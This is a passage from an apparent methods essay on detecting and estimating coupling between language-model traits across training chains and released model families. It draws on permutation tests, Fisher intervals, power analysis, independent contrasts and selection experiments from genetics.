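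To search all 190 pairs, the experimenter must reassign each trait's records separately and take the strongest of the 190 correlations each time. Even six chains allow an enormous number of joint reassignments, so the smallest possible p-value is no longer limited to 1/n!. But separate reassignment breaks up the overlap between traits, which makes the cut-off about as strict as Bonferroni's. With six chains and normally distributed changes, a correlation would have to reach about 0.99, so the invented result of 0.92 would not pass.

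### Swapping within blocks

Chains that followed different procedures are not exchangeable. If an experimenter pooled the filtered and unfiltered chains of Guo and colleagues and swapped traits among them, the filter alone would make regular verb forms and the score for form and meaning appear strongly linked.

The remedy is to swap records only between exchangeable chains. Suppose that in the six-chain example, chains 1, 3 and 6 had a filter and chains 2, 4 and 5 did not. The filtered chains gained an average of 4.3 points of formality and 3.3 of hedging, while the others lost an average of 2.3 points of each. Swapping within each group of three allows 3! × 3! = 36 pairings. The five pairings that did as well as the true one in the original test all kept records within these groups, so the count stays at five and the one-sided p-value rises from 5/720 to 5/36, or 0.14. Much of the original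 correlation came from the difference between the groups. Subtracting each group's averages lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.63.

Blocks reduce the number of possible pairings. The smallest possible p-value is 0.028 with two blocks of three chains and 0.125 with three blocks of two. *Multi-level block permutation* describes this loss of power as unavoidable but likely to be small in large datasets. Five seeded models with four chains each still allow nearly eight million pairings within blocks.

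For seeded models, swapping traits among the four chains of each model tests whether the traits move together after the chains leave their shared starting point. To test instead whether seeded models that become more formal also hedge more, the experimenter can average each model's four chains and swap traits among the five averages, which gives 120 pairings.

### Dependence without a cause

A low p-value shows that the two traits are dependent across chains if the chains are exchangeable. If they aren't, the lack of exchangeability may explain the low p-value instead. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* makes the same point about neurons, where shuffling trials tests both whether the trials are independent and alike and whether the neurons are independent of each other. Chains that share random seeds, or that were scored by different versions of a judge, can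 therefore produce a low p-value even if their traits are unrelated.

Even if the chains are exchangeable, the test cannot distinguish a direct effect from a third factor that varies between chains or from a shared scoring error. A high p-value also doesn't show that two traits are unlinked, because a test with only a few chains will detect only the strongest links. A confidence interval for the correlation gives the range of link strengths consistent with the data.

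The test's main weakness is that it misses a coupling that acts identically in every chain. Suppose training raises formality by 8 points in all six chains, and each extra point of formality adds half a point of hedging, so hedging rises by 4 points in all six. Every swapped pairing then matches a rise of 8 with a rise of 4, just as the true pairing does. Any small differences in scores between chains are measurement error, so the p-value is no more likely to be low than it would be for unlinked traits.

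The same property protects the test from a third factor that acts identically in every chain. If a sampling rule raised formality by 8 points and hedging by 4 without any link between them, no statistic computed from these chains could distinguish that from real coupling.

This kind of coupling becomes visible if the chains drift apart, because a chain that gains more formality than average will also gain more hedging. Training on fewer examples per generation increases the drift; by the earlier formula, using a quarter of the examples doubles its standard deviation. This helps only until the traits saturate. When nearly all of the change is common to the chains, the experimenter has to change formality directly and see whether hedging changes too.

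## Estimating the strength of a coupling and the number of chains needed

The two-sided p-value of 0.014 in the six-chain example is evidence that formality and hedging are linked, but it doesn't measure the strength of the link. A correlation of only 0.32 across sixty chains would have about the same p-value. A developer who wants to make a model less formal needs to know roughly how much hedging changes with each point of formality, and how uncertain that estimate is.

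### Covariance, correlation and slope

The *covariance matrix* of the changes holds each trait's variance across chains on its diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. Dividing the sums already worked out for the six chains (90, 57.5 and 66) by 5, one less than the number of chains, gives the matrix in squared percentage points:

| | Formality | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 18.0 | 13.2 |
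| Hedging | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The correlation is 13.2/√(18.0 × 11.5), or 0.92. The slope of hedging on formality is 13.2/18.0, or 0.73, so a chain that gains one point more formality than the average chain tends to gain 0.73 points more hedging.

Two traits can be highly correlated even if the slope between them is trivial. If the standard deviation across chains were 10 points for formality and 0.5 points for hedging, a correlation of 0.9 would give a slope of 0.045, so chains that were 10 points more formal would score only 0.45 points higher on hedging, on average. The slope also describes only chains that drifted on their own. Training a model to be more formal might change its hedging by a different amount or not at all.

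Independent errors in measuring either trait pull the correlation towards zero (the attenuation described earlier), but only those in formality shrink the slope of hedging on formality. An experimenter who cares mainly about the slope should therefore focus on scoring formality accurately.

### An interval for the correlation

The usual confidence interval for a correlation comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so estimates of a strong correlation bunch up below that limit. Fisher's transformation removes most of the bunching:

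z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

*Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* (Shieh, 2021) gives the standard deviation of Fisher's z as approximately 1/√(n − 3) for n independent pairs. For the six chains, r = 0.92 becomes z = 1.57, with a standard deviation of 1/√3, or 0.58. The range within 1.96 standard deviations of z is 0.44 to 2.70, which converts back to a 95 per cent interval for the correlation of about 0.41 to 0.99. Formality might therefore account for anywhere from a sixth of the variance in hedging to nearly all of it. The interval for the slope is also wide, from 0.29 to 1.17.

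If the six chains had given a correlation of 0.8, the interval would have run from −0.03 to 0.98. Because that interval includes zero, even a correlation this strong would have been compatible with no link.

These intervals assume normally distributed changes. Humphreys, Puth and colleagues (2018), in *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic*, drew 1,000 samples from normal populations for each of several sample sizes and true correlations. With 10, 20 or 30 pairs, Fisher's interval contained the true correlation 93 to 96 per cent of the time. They also confirm that sample correlations are, on average, slightly smaller than the true one. With six chains and a true correlation of 0.7, the shortfall is about 0.03, while the estimate's standard deviation across experiments is more than 0.2. Humphreys and colleagues advise against correcting for the bias because the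 available corrections can make the estimate less precise.

### How many chains

An experimenter can turn Fisher's formula round to plan an experiment. To detect a true correlation four times out of five at the two-sided 5 per cent level, the number of chains is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3,

where z is the transformed true correlation. The value 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power.

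| True correlation | Chains for 80 per cent power | Smallest significant correlation with that many chains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 0.14 |

*Sample size determination and power analysis using the G\*Power software* also gives 29 for a correlation of 0.5, and *Unbiased distance correlation with sample-size-aware confidence bounds for comparative omics network analysis* gives 194 for 0.2.

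The approximation is rough for few chains. With seven, the real power could be several percentage points away from 80 per cent even if the changes are normal, and further away if one chain has saturated or collapsed. The approximation improves quickly as chains are added. With ten pairs and a true correlation of 0.7, the formula predicts 63 per cent power, and the three tests that Humphreys and colleagues simulated had 65 to 69 per cent. Their false-positive rates are harder to accept. They describe the ordinary test as conservative because it wrongly found a correlation in only 2 to 3 per cent of samples, but for normal data theory gives exactly 5 per cent, and their permutation test came close to that. Counting only the false positives in one direction would give a rate near 2.5 per cent, so experimenters shouldn't rely on the ordinary test being conservative.

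With five runs per condition, the number that Guo and colleagues used, a test would miss even a true correlation of 0.9 about four times in ten. Searching many pairs requires even more chains. With the Bonferroni threshold for 190 pairs, detecting a correlation of 0.7 takes about 30 instead of 14.

Small experiments also give exaggerated estimates of the couplings they detect. With six chains, only correlations beyond ±0.81 are significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, any significant positive estimate will be much too high. Researchers can address this by publishing the interval whether or not the result is significant, and by estimating the strength again from new chains.

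### What more generations buy

Running each chain for longer does not add independent cases, but it lets the chains drift further apart, so the same measurement noise hides less of the difference between them. Suppose drift adds a variance of 1 per generation to each trait, and scoring adds a variance of 4. After t generations, the reliability of a score is t/(t + 4), which is 0.2 after one generation and 0.67 after eight. If the two traits have independent errors and a true correlation of 0.7, the number of chains needed falls steeply:

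| Generations | Reliability | Expected correlation | Chains for 80 per cent power | Generations trained in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 399 | 399 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 62 | 248 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 34 | 272 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 21 | 420 |

Total training is lowest when each chain runs for about four generations, at which point drift has contributed as much variance as the noise. Beyond that, lengthening the chains adds more training than it saves by reducing the number of chains needed.

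All this assumes that the traits can drift freely. If only a fraction α of a deviation survives into the next generation, the variance across chains levels off at 1/(1 − α²) in the same units. With α = 0.5, that limit is 1.33, so the reliability never exceeds 0.25, and the experimenter needs about 250 chains whether they last five generations or fifty. Later generations of such a chain are partly fresh draws, so they still carry information, but using it requires analyzing the whole record rather than comparing only the final scores.

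In an extreme example, Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence*, kept populations of the nematode *C. elegans* in a constant environment for 240 generations and tracked how often individuals switched between moving forwards, moving backwards and staying still. The average switching rates did not diverge from those of the ancestral population, which Mallard and colleagues attribute to selection against extremes. However, the genetic variances and covariances of the same traits did diverge between replicate populations. Comparing only the averages would have left almost no variation to correlate, and another hundred generations would probably not have helped.

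### Dividing a budget

More answers per chain also raise reliability. In the earlier model of drift, a trait with share μ gains a variance of μ(1 − μ)/M per generation from M training examples. Scoring it on m independent answers adds an error variance of μ(1 − μ)/m. The share cancels, and after t generations the reliability is approximately

mt/(mt + M).

With 1,000 training examples per generation, scoring each trait on 250 answers gives the noise of 4 in the table above. Reliability depends only on the number of answers per generation times the number of generations, so ten generations scored on 300 answers each are as reliable as three generations scored on 1,000 each.

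Which of these is cheaper depends on prices. Suppose that producing and training one generation costs as much as generating and scoring 300 answers for each trait, and that the experimenter scores only the last generation. One unit of cost is then one scored answer for each trait. For a true correlation of 0.7 and 80 per cent power:

| Generations | Answers per trait | Reliability | Chains | Total cost (thousands of units) |
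|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.33 | 142 | 114 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 27 | 51 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.83 | 21 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 62 | 192 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.75 | 27 | 89 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.97 | 15 | 90 |

Within a chain, it is best to spend equal amounts on training and scoring, because that maximizes the product of generations and answers. Once the reliability reaches about 0.75, or slightly more if the correlation is strong, further money is better spent on extra chains. Small departures from the best plan make little difference, so a rough estimate of the prices is good enough. The worst plan in the table pays for ten generations of training but spends too little on scoring.

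Two considerations can override this arithmetic. A claim about the tenth generation requires chains that reach it, because a coupling at generation 3 may have changed by then. If a judge favours some chains over others, improving the judge or adding others should take priority over collecting more answers.

### Showing that a coupling is negligible

Suppose six chains give a correlation of 0.1. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.77 to 0.84, so the result hardly restricts the coupling. To claim that a coupling is negligible, the experimenter has to choose a bound in advance, such as ±0.3, and show that the correlation lies inside it.

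The common method is a pair of one-sided tests, one against each end of the range. It amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent interval falls within the bounds. Shieh's figures show how many cases this takes:

| Bound on the correlation | Fewest chains with which the paired tests can succeed | Chains for 80 per cent power if the true correlation is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 32 | 93 |
| ±0.2 | 69 | 212 |
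| ±0.1 | 272 | 854 |

With fewer chains than the middle column lists, the interval is wider than the permitted range, so even an observed correlation of zero would not rule out correlations outside that range. More chains are needed if the true correlation is small but not zero. For a bound of ±0.3, the number rises from 93 to 145 if the true correlation is 0.1, and to 546 if it is 0.2. By the same formula, a laboratory that can run about 32 chains could rule out correlations beyond ±0.5.

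Shieh considers the paired tests deficient because they have no power in small samples, and proposes cut-offs that make the error rate exactly 5 per cent when the true correlation is at the bound. With 25 cases and a bound of ±0.2, the new test counts a correlation as negligible if the sample value falls within about ±0.021. Such a result is very weak evidence, because it would occur about 8 per cent of the time if the true correlation were zero and 5 per cent of the time if it were 0.2. Even a sample correlation of zero from 25 chains has a 95 per cent interval of −0.40 to 0.40, and few readers would call a correlation of 0.40 negligible. The stricter paired tests seem the better choice for experiments on chains, because they do not count a correlation as negligible when the sample is too small to establish it.

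Poor measurement shrinks the observed correlation, which makes it easier to mistake a real coupling for a negligible one. With a reliability of 0.2 for both traits, a true correlation of 0.9 appears as 0.18. The experimenter therefore has to tighten the bound on the observed correlation by the same factor. If both reliabilities are 0.5, ruling out true correlations beyond ±0.3 means ruling out observed ones beyond ±0.15, which takes about 380 chains. Raising the reliability first usually takes much less effort.

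Bounding the slope is often more useful than bounding the correlation. A developer may not mind a correlation of 0.5 if a ten-point change in formality comes with less than a one-point change in hedging. The conclusion still covers only chains that drifted freely. In the invented characters of Hahm and colleagues, some pairs of behaviours both stayed near zero until training on one brought out the other.

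### Covariance among drifting populations

Genetics also has a theory of where the covariance between chains comes from. In 1979 Russell Lande showed that when populations descended from the same ancestors drift apart, the covariance matrix of their average traits (B) is expected to be proportional to the genetic covariance matrix within the ancestral population (G), as in the drift model's formula B = G(t/Nₑ). The parents of each generation are a finite sample, and a sample's average differs from the population's average most in the directions in which individuals vary most. If genes that make an animal larger also tend to make it bolder, parents who happen to be larger than average will also tend to be bolder than average.

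The same calculation works for the text example, in which 30 per cent of the training examples are formal, 20 per cent hedge and 12 per cent do both. Across individual examples, the variances are 2,100 and 1,600 squared percentage points and the covariance is 600. Ten generations of 1,000 examples multiply all three by 10/1,000, so the variances across chains should be 21 and 16 and the covariance 6. More generations or smaller batches would increase all three by the same factor, leaving the correlation at 0.33 and the slope of hedging on formality at 0.29. Because the values across chains are proportional to those across examples, researchers can also predict a coupling before running any chains.

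Biologists mostly use the result to test whether drift could explain existing differences between species. *Skull variation in Afro-Eurasian monkeys* explains that the number of generations and the population size are constant within any one comparison, so the test needs only the shapes of the two matrices. Genetic covariances are hard to measure, so biologists commonly substitute the covariances of visible traits within groups. *EvolQG*, which describes a software package for these tests, recommends at least 20 traits and 8 groups. It also warns that a match between the matrices shows only that the pattern is compatible with drift, so selection may still have produced it.

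### Flies that drifted along one axis

Replicate populations with a known history give a much clearer case. The fruit-fly experiment in *Shared genetic architecture links energy metabolism, behavior and starvation resistance* began with one base population. For about 250 generations, the researchers raised the larvae of six "Selected" populations on food with a quarter of the usual nutrients and those of six "Control" populations on the standard diet. Each population had an effective size of only about 100 to 120, so drift was strong.

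Selected flies came to die sooner when starved than Control flies did, after an average of 94 hours compared with 121, and they showed signs of a greater capacity to generate energy. To remove the effect of the diets, the researchers subtracted the group average from each population's score on nine measures, including fat content, mitochondrial DNA, walking activity and time to death without food. They then looked for the single axis, or weighted combination of measures, along which the remaining deviations varied most.

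That axis accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. If the nine measures were unrelated and the number of populations unlimited, any axis would account for about 11 per cent, but with only twelve populations, some axis always accounts for well over that by chance. The researchers therefore applied the swap test within blocks to all nine measures, shuffling each one separately among the populations within each diet group, 100,000 times. The leading axis of the shuffled data accounted for about 30 per cent on average, compared with the observed 43 per cent (p = 0.0015).

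Populations at one end of the axis were active and had more mitochondrial DNA, less fat and less resistance to starvation. The researchers call this end "power" and the opposite end "endurance". The Selected populations had moved towards "power" on average, so drift within each diet group had followed the same axis as the response to the poor diet. If separate sets of genes controlled activity and fat, chance changes in one set would be unrelated to changes in the other, and populations on the same diet would scatter in all directions.

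Shared scoring errors are unlikely to explain the axis, because the researchers measured most of the traits on different flies in separate experiments. Independent errors probably made the axis look weaker than it is, since most measures had only one to three samples per population.

The researchers measured two traits, activity and the time of a fly's last movement, on the same individuals, so they could estimate the correlation both across populations and across individuals. It was −0.95 across populations on the same diet and −0.18 across individual flies within a population. Fisher's interval for −0.95, with one case deducted for the difference between the diet groups, would run from about −0.81 to −0.99, and the real uncertainty is larger because the estimate has already been corrected for noise. Even so, the gap between the two correlations is large. Anyone who had studied only a single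 population, or had substituted visible covariances for genetic ones as the skull studies do, would have judged the traits almost unrelated. The correlation between two traits across one model's answers might be just as poor a guide to their correlation across chains.

The fly result also has weak points. The researchers call it an inadvertent discovery, so a new set of populations would be a stronger test. One Control population, C4, resembled the Selected populations on many of the measures and probably contributes a lot to the axis.

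### When the covariance itself changes

Lande's proportionality holds only while the genetic covariances stay roughly constant. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* argues that they cannot remain stable over tens to hundreds of generations, because mutation and drift change them unpredictably. Mallard and colleagues' results in worms support this. Yet over millions of years, species do tend to diverge in the directions in which individuals vary, a pattern that *Bridging developmental and statistical approaches to variation and evolution* describes as hard to explain. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* attributes the pattern in fly wings to selection. A match between these directions is therefore better evidence of drift in replicate populations with a common history than in species with no record of past selection.

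Selection can also alter the correlation. Chantepie and Chevin (2020), in *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?*, analysed pairs of traits for which mutation favours one correlation and selection another. In very large populations, the resulting correlation doesn't depend on how strong selection is. In small ones, weak selection leaves it close to the correlation that mutation favours, while strong selection moves it towards a compromise between the two. A filter on training text is a form of selection, and chains trained on small batches resemble small populations. A correlation of 0.7 measured under a light filter may therefore not hold under a strict one, and an experimenter would need new chains to check.

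## Released model families, where chains cannot be rerun

A developer's released models form a single chain of a few generations, and outsiders cannot run new ones. Even unlinked traits often correlate along such a chain. The developer also changes the training data, the methods and often the model's size between releases, so each change in a trait combines chance with the effects of deliberate choices. If each new version of a chatbot flatters less and refuses more, that pattern is not enough to conclude that reducing flattery makes models more cautious. Other developers' releases supply more chains, but these aren't replicates of the first.

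### Twelve open models

In *The Moving Target* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues compared three successive releases from each of four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks under three prompt wordings, for 180 evaluations in total. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether it recognises toxic text, and XSTest tests whether it can tell harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. Fan and colleagues adapted every benchmark except TruthfulQA for chat models, so scores on those four are not comparable with published ones.

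They call any change between releases drift, whatever its cause. To see how large a change noise alone would produce, they pooled the three releases' answers for each line, benchmark and wording into one rate of correct answers, then simulated new scores for every release from that rate. In this no-drift reference, the scores of neighbouring releases differed by 2.2 points on average, ignoring the sign, compared with 8.0 points for the real scores.

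The size of the reference is easy to check. A score near 55 per cent on 200 questions has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and averaging three independent wordings lowers that to 2.0. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 2.9 points and an average absolute size of 2.3. But the wordings share their questions, so they are not fully independent. If a model's answers never depended on the wording, the reference would be √3 times as large, or 3.8 points, which is still less than half of the observed change.

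The scores therefore moved by more than this noise explains, and 19 of the 40 changes were decreases. Fan and colleagues conclude that a trust score applies to one release and that evaluators should measure it again for the next. Their data support this well. We cannot tell from the data how much of the movement was chance drift, because developers release only one model from each recipe. Some of the "generations" are also not successive. Yi-1.5-6B and Yi-1.5-9B, counted as Yi's second and third, were released together and differ in size.

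### Four lines, 24 pairings

Fan and colleagues also report that truthfulness and fairness moved together, with a correlation of 0.59 over the eight changes. They present this as description and base no recommendation on it. Their published scores give these changes, in percentage points, where fairness is the average of BBQ and CrowS-Pairs:

| Line | Truthfulness, 1st to 2nd release | Truthfulness, 2nd to 3rd | Fairness, 1st to 2nd | Fairness, 2nd to 3rd |
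|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | −2.0 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen | 8.8 | −26.6 | 16.1 | −12.9 |
| Mistral | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemma | −9.6 | −5.5 | −2.9 | 20.5 |

The correlation comes entirely from Qwen. The other six changes correlate at −0.18. When each line contributes only its total change in the two traits from first to third release, the correlation is −0.08.

The published 95 per cent interval of 0.37 to 0.74 comes from resampling the counts of correct answers, so it reflects how precisely the study measured these twelve models, not how much the result might differ for another four lines. Fisher's interval for eight independent pairs would run from −0.20 to 0.91, and even that is too narrow, because both changes in a line depend on the same middle release.

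The swapping test fits this case better because it can keep each line's two changes together. Four lines allow 24 pairings, and six of them give a correlation of at least 0.59, so the one-sided p-value is 0.25. Nobody predicted the direction, so the two-sided p-value is more appropriate, and it is 9/24, or 0.38. The six pairings are exactly those that match Qwen's fairness record with its own truthfulness record. The true pairing has the lowest correlation of the six, so matching the other three lines correctly gives a weaker association than mismatching them.

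The two safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and XSTest, are a stronger candidate for real coupling. Their changes correlate at 0.82, and the true pairing ranks above all 23 others. This gives a p-value of 0.042, the lowest possible with four model lines. But five benchmarks form ten pairs, and if none were linked and the pairs were independent, at least one would still rank first about a third of the time. The question format could also explain the correlation. Both benchmarks ask yes-or-no questions, and Yi's first release scored 47 and 52 per cent on them, about what guessing would give. Its later rise on both may only mean that Yi had learned to handle the format.

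Even these p-values assume that the lines are exchangeable, which is doubtful. Gemma grew from 7 to 9 to 12 billion parameters and Yi from 6 to 9, while Qwen and Mistral stayed at 7. The gaps between releases ranged from zero to nine months. If we swap only between Qwen and Mistral, there are just two possible pairings, so the p-value is at least 0.5.

### Relatives and neighbours

Most of the millions of models in public repositories are variants of a few ancestors, so adding more of them to the sample provides little independent evidence of coupling. If one base model happens to be both formal and cautious, a hundred fine-tuned copies will tend to be both because they inherit the same coincidence.

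Models from the same family can resemble each other even in odd details of behaviour. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranks adjectives by how strongly they change each model's responses when added to a prompt. The rankings for two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o-mini, correlated at 0.44, while those for models from different families correlated at close to zero. The strength of the resemblance depends on the measure. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 for one family on pooled scores and 0.556 on another composite, so no single figure can correct every comparison for family resemblance.

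Agreement alone also overstates how closely models are related, because models that answer correctly will agree even if they are unrelated. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models' verdicts on software packages were worth about 1.6 independent ones, but that figure alone doesn't show how closely the models are related.

A model's brand name is an unreliable guide to its ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which compares models' weights, found that a leaked model from Mistral was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. Researchers can also infer family trees from models' outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) did this for 111 open and 45 closed models, and found that distance on the tree predicted benchmark scores. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) built a tree of 305 models,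 which revealed undocumented relationships and showed that families changed at different speeds.

Even unrelated developers train on much the same web pages, adopt one another's methods and sometimes train on one another's outputs. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. If changes were random, a fine-tuned model should resemble its parent more than its siblings, the other models fine-tuned from that parent, because two siblings differ by two sets of changes. They found that siblings resembled each other more, which suggests that developers change models in similar ways. Their evidence comes from descriptions of the models, such as licences, languages and tasks, and behaviour may follow a different pattern.

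Model size is another common influence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier analyses in which a single factor dominated benchmark scores and correlated strongly with size.

### Independent contrasts

Biologists have the same problem when they compare related species. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) illustrates it with 40 imaginary species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits evolved independently, but an ordinary regression showed a significant link between them because the groups had drifted apart on both traits, forming two clusters on the graph. Felsenstein put the number of independent points nearer to 3 than to 40. Ranking the values barely helped, and choosing species at random from the two groups would not help either.

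His solution was to compare differences that arose on separate branches of the family tree. The difference between two siblings depends only on what changed after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair elsewhere in the tree. The method assumes that traits change as random walks and that the tree and its branch lengths are known, where a branch's length is the variance a trait is expected to gain along it.

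In a hypothetical example, base models A and B descend from one ancestor, and each has two fine-tuned versions. For both traits, the branch from the ancestor to each base model has length 7, and the branch from a base model to each of its fine-tuned versions has length 2.

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
| Hedging | 12 | 10 | 20 | 18 |

Across the four models, formality and hedging correlate at 0.76. Four models give three independent contrasts, and dividing each by its expected standard deviation puts them on one scale:

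| Contrast | Formality | Hedging | Standard deviation | Scaled formality | Scaled hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 − A1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B2 − B1 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average of B − average of A | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The contrast between two siblings has a variance of 2 + 2 = 4. The average of two siblings only estimates their base model, with an error variance of 1, so the third contrast has a variance of (7 + 1) + (7 + 1) = 16. The direction of each subtraction is arbitrary, so the correlation uses the products of the contrasts without subtracting an average. The products sum to −2 − 2 + 4 = 0, so the correlation falls from 0.76 to zero.

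For language models, the first obstacle is establishing the family tree. A model merged from two others has two parents, and a model trained on a competitor's answers has a link to that competitor that no tree shows. Inferring the tree from behaviour is circular, since models that have converged on the same style may look related. Felsenstein warned of this problem when trees are inferred from the traits under study.

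When only some relationships are certain, he suggested using separate pairs of close relatives, such as two seals and two whales, and counting how often the two traits differ in the same direction. For language models, each pair could be two fine-tuned versions of one base, with a different base for every pair. If the more formal version also hedges more in all six pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.03, whereas five pairs are too few to get below 0.05 even if they all agree.

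Contrasts do not remove the effects of a shared environment. Felsenstein noted that ancestry matters little when traits respond immediately to present conditions, but a correlation may then simply reflect those conditions. Training each release from scratch on current data comes close to this case, because the release inherits little from its predecessor's weights and that year's popular training methods can shift both traits in every model line.

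### One change in one ancestor

A sudden change in one ancestor can make the method fail even when the tree is correct. Suppose the developer of base model B switched to a scholarly training set that added 24 points to both formality and hedging. Both fine-tuned versions of B inherit the increase, and the third contrast grows from (2, 2) to (8, 8). The correlation of the contrasts rises from 0 to 0.87, although within each pair the more formal model still hedges less.

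Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated this problem with two groups of species. Two traits evolved independently, except that both jumped once, by unrelated amounts, on the branch leading to one group. The larger the jump was relative to ordinary change, the more often independent contrasts gave a significant result, because the one extreme contrast it produced far outweighed the many small ones in determining the slope.

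Their remedy is to fit a rival model in which a single event shifted both traits. If the event explains the association, the traits should be unrelated among relatives on the same side of it, but if one trait depends on the other, the link should appear there too. This is a fair test of a claim about language models if each side has enough relatives and they still differ in both traits.

Founder effects occur among released models. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the task labels on Hugging Face to trace models that process images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tuned versions of text-generation models, only 50 carried an image-and-text label. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned models with that label, 1,005 had a parent that already carried it. One parent accounted for 28 per cent of the recorded links between such models.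 Any quirk of that parent could therefore appear together with vision in many descendants, and a survey that counted each descendant separately would find a convincing but accidental correlation.

### Reading claims about released models

A reader can check most claims about released families without rerunning anything:

- Count separately developed lines. Releases, sizes and fine-tuned versions within a line add much less evidence.
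- Leave out each line in turn, and each major ancestor. If the correlation disappears, it describes that line or ancestor.
- Look for changes in size, date or prompt format that coincide with the changes in both traits.
- Ask how many pairs of traits the claimant could have chosen from.
- Check what the confidence interval resamples. Only resampling whole lines allows for differences between them.
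- Note when each model was scored. As *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* points out, a hosted model can change while the code and prompts stay the same.

*Evolutionary Sample Size and Consilience in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis* recommends combining evidence from different fields when experiments are difficult or impossible. Outsiders who study open models can also experiment by training a released model on one trait and measuring the other. Without such an experiment, even a large survey of releases can show only dependence between the traits.

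Fan and colleagues' study of four lines supports only the claim that truthfulness and fairness rose and fell together in Qwen, with no clear association in the other three. A survey of several dozen lines could support the stronger claim that releases that gain more formality than others of similar size and date also tend to gain more hedging, and that no single line or ancestor accounts for the pattern. That would be enough to predict one trait from the other in a new release of the same kind.

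## How breeding experiments test for coupling

Animal breeders can test whether changing one trait changes another, which a survey of released models cannot do. They choose the parents of each generation based on one trait, then compare the change in that trait (the *direct response*) with the change in a trait they ignored when choosing (the *correlated response*).

Edwards, Rollmann and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, used this method to find out what else changes when fruit flies become more aggressive. They divided one mixed population into six lines. In each generation, they let males compete for a droplet of food and counted kicks, chases and other hostile acts over two minutes. They then bred from the 20 most aggressive of 50 males in two "high" lines, the 20 least aggressive in two "low" lines, and 20 males chosen regardless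 of score in two control lines. After about 25 generations, male aggression in the high and low lines differed by 3.3 standard deviations. Female aggression, which the researchers had never selected for, also differed.

Genetic theory predicts the size of both responses. For one generation of selection on trait X,

direct response of X = i × h²(X) × σ(X)

correlated response of Y = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × σ(Y).

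Here i is the intensity of selection (how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, in standard deviations), σ is a trait's standard deviation across individuals, and r is the genetic correlation (the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits). The heritability h² is the share of a trait's variance that parents pass on, and h is its square root. If r is zero, selection on X should not change Y, though Y will still drift.

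### Why one high line and one low line are not enough

Drift alone will make a high line and a low line differ in many traits unrelated to the selection. Falconer (1973), in *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, therefore ran a selection experiment six times. Each replicate had a large line, a small line and a control line, all bred from eight pairs of mice per generation. Falconer argued that a single pair of lines could never establish that a difference in another trait was causally related to body weight, but that a difference in the same direction in all six replicates would be firm evidence of a connection. Chance alone would produce such agreement only 3 per cent of the time, as with six pairs of related models.

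The results for body weight show how misleading one replicate can be. Averaged over the six replicates, the response was steady for ten generations, and the realized heritability (the response per unit of selection applied) was 40 per cent for upward selection and 33 per cent for downward selection. In individual replicates, it ranged from 25 to 46 per cent upwards and from 16 to 50 per cent downwards. An experimenter with only one replicate would not have noticed how uncertain the estimate was, because the usual standard error, calculated from the scatter of generations around a fitted line, was less than half the one Falconer calculated from the differences between replicates. By the larger standard error, the gap between 40 and 33 per cent was not significant.

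Falconer divided the mice into replicates to measure the drift. Replication does not make the estimated response more accurate. In theory, one large population with the same total number of mice would estimate the response as accurately, because it drifts less.

The control lines show how much traits change without selection. Over 23 generations, the controls came to have fewer fertile matings and smaller litters, and they weaned a smaller share of their young. The large lines ended slightly less productive than the controls, and the small lines about half as productive. Without controls, an experimenter might have attributed the whole decline in the large lines to their size. With only a large line and a control line, the experimenter would have missed the much bigger loss in the small lines.

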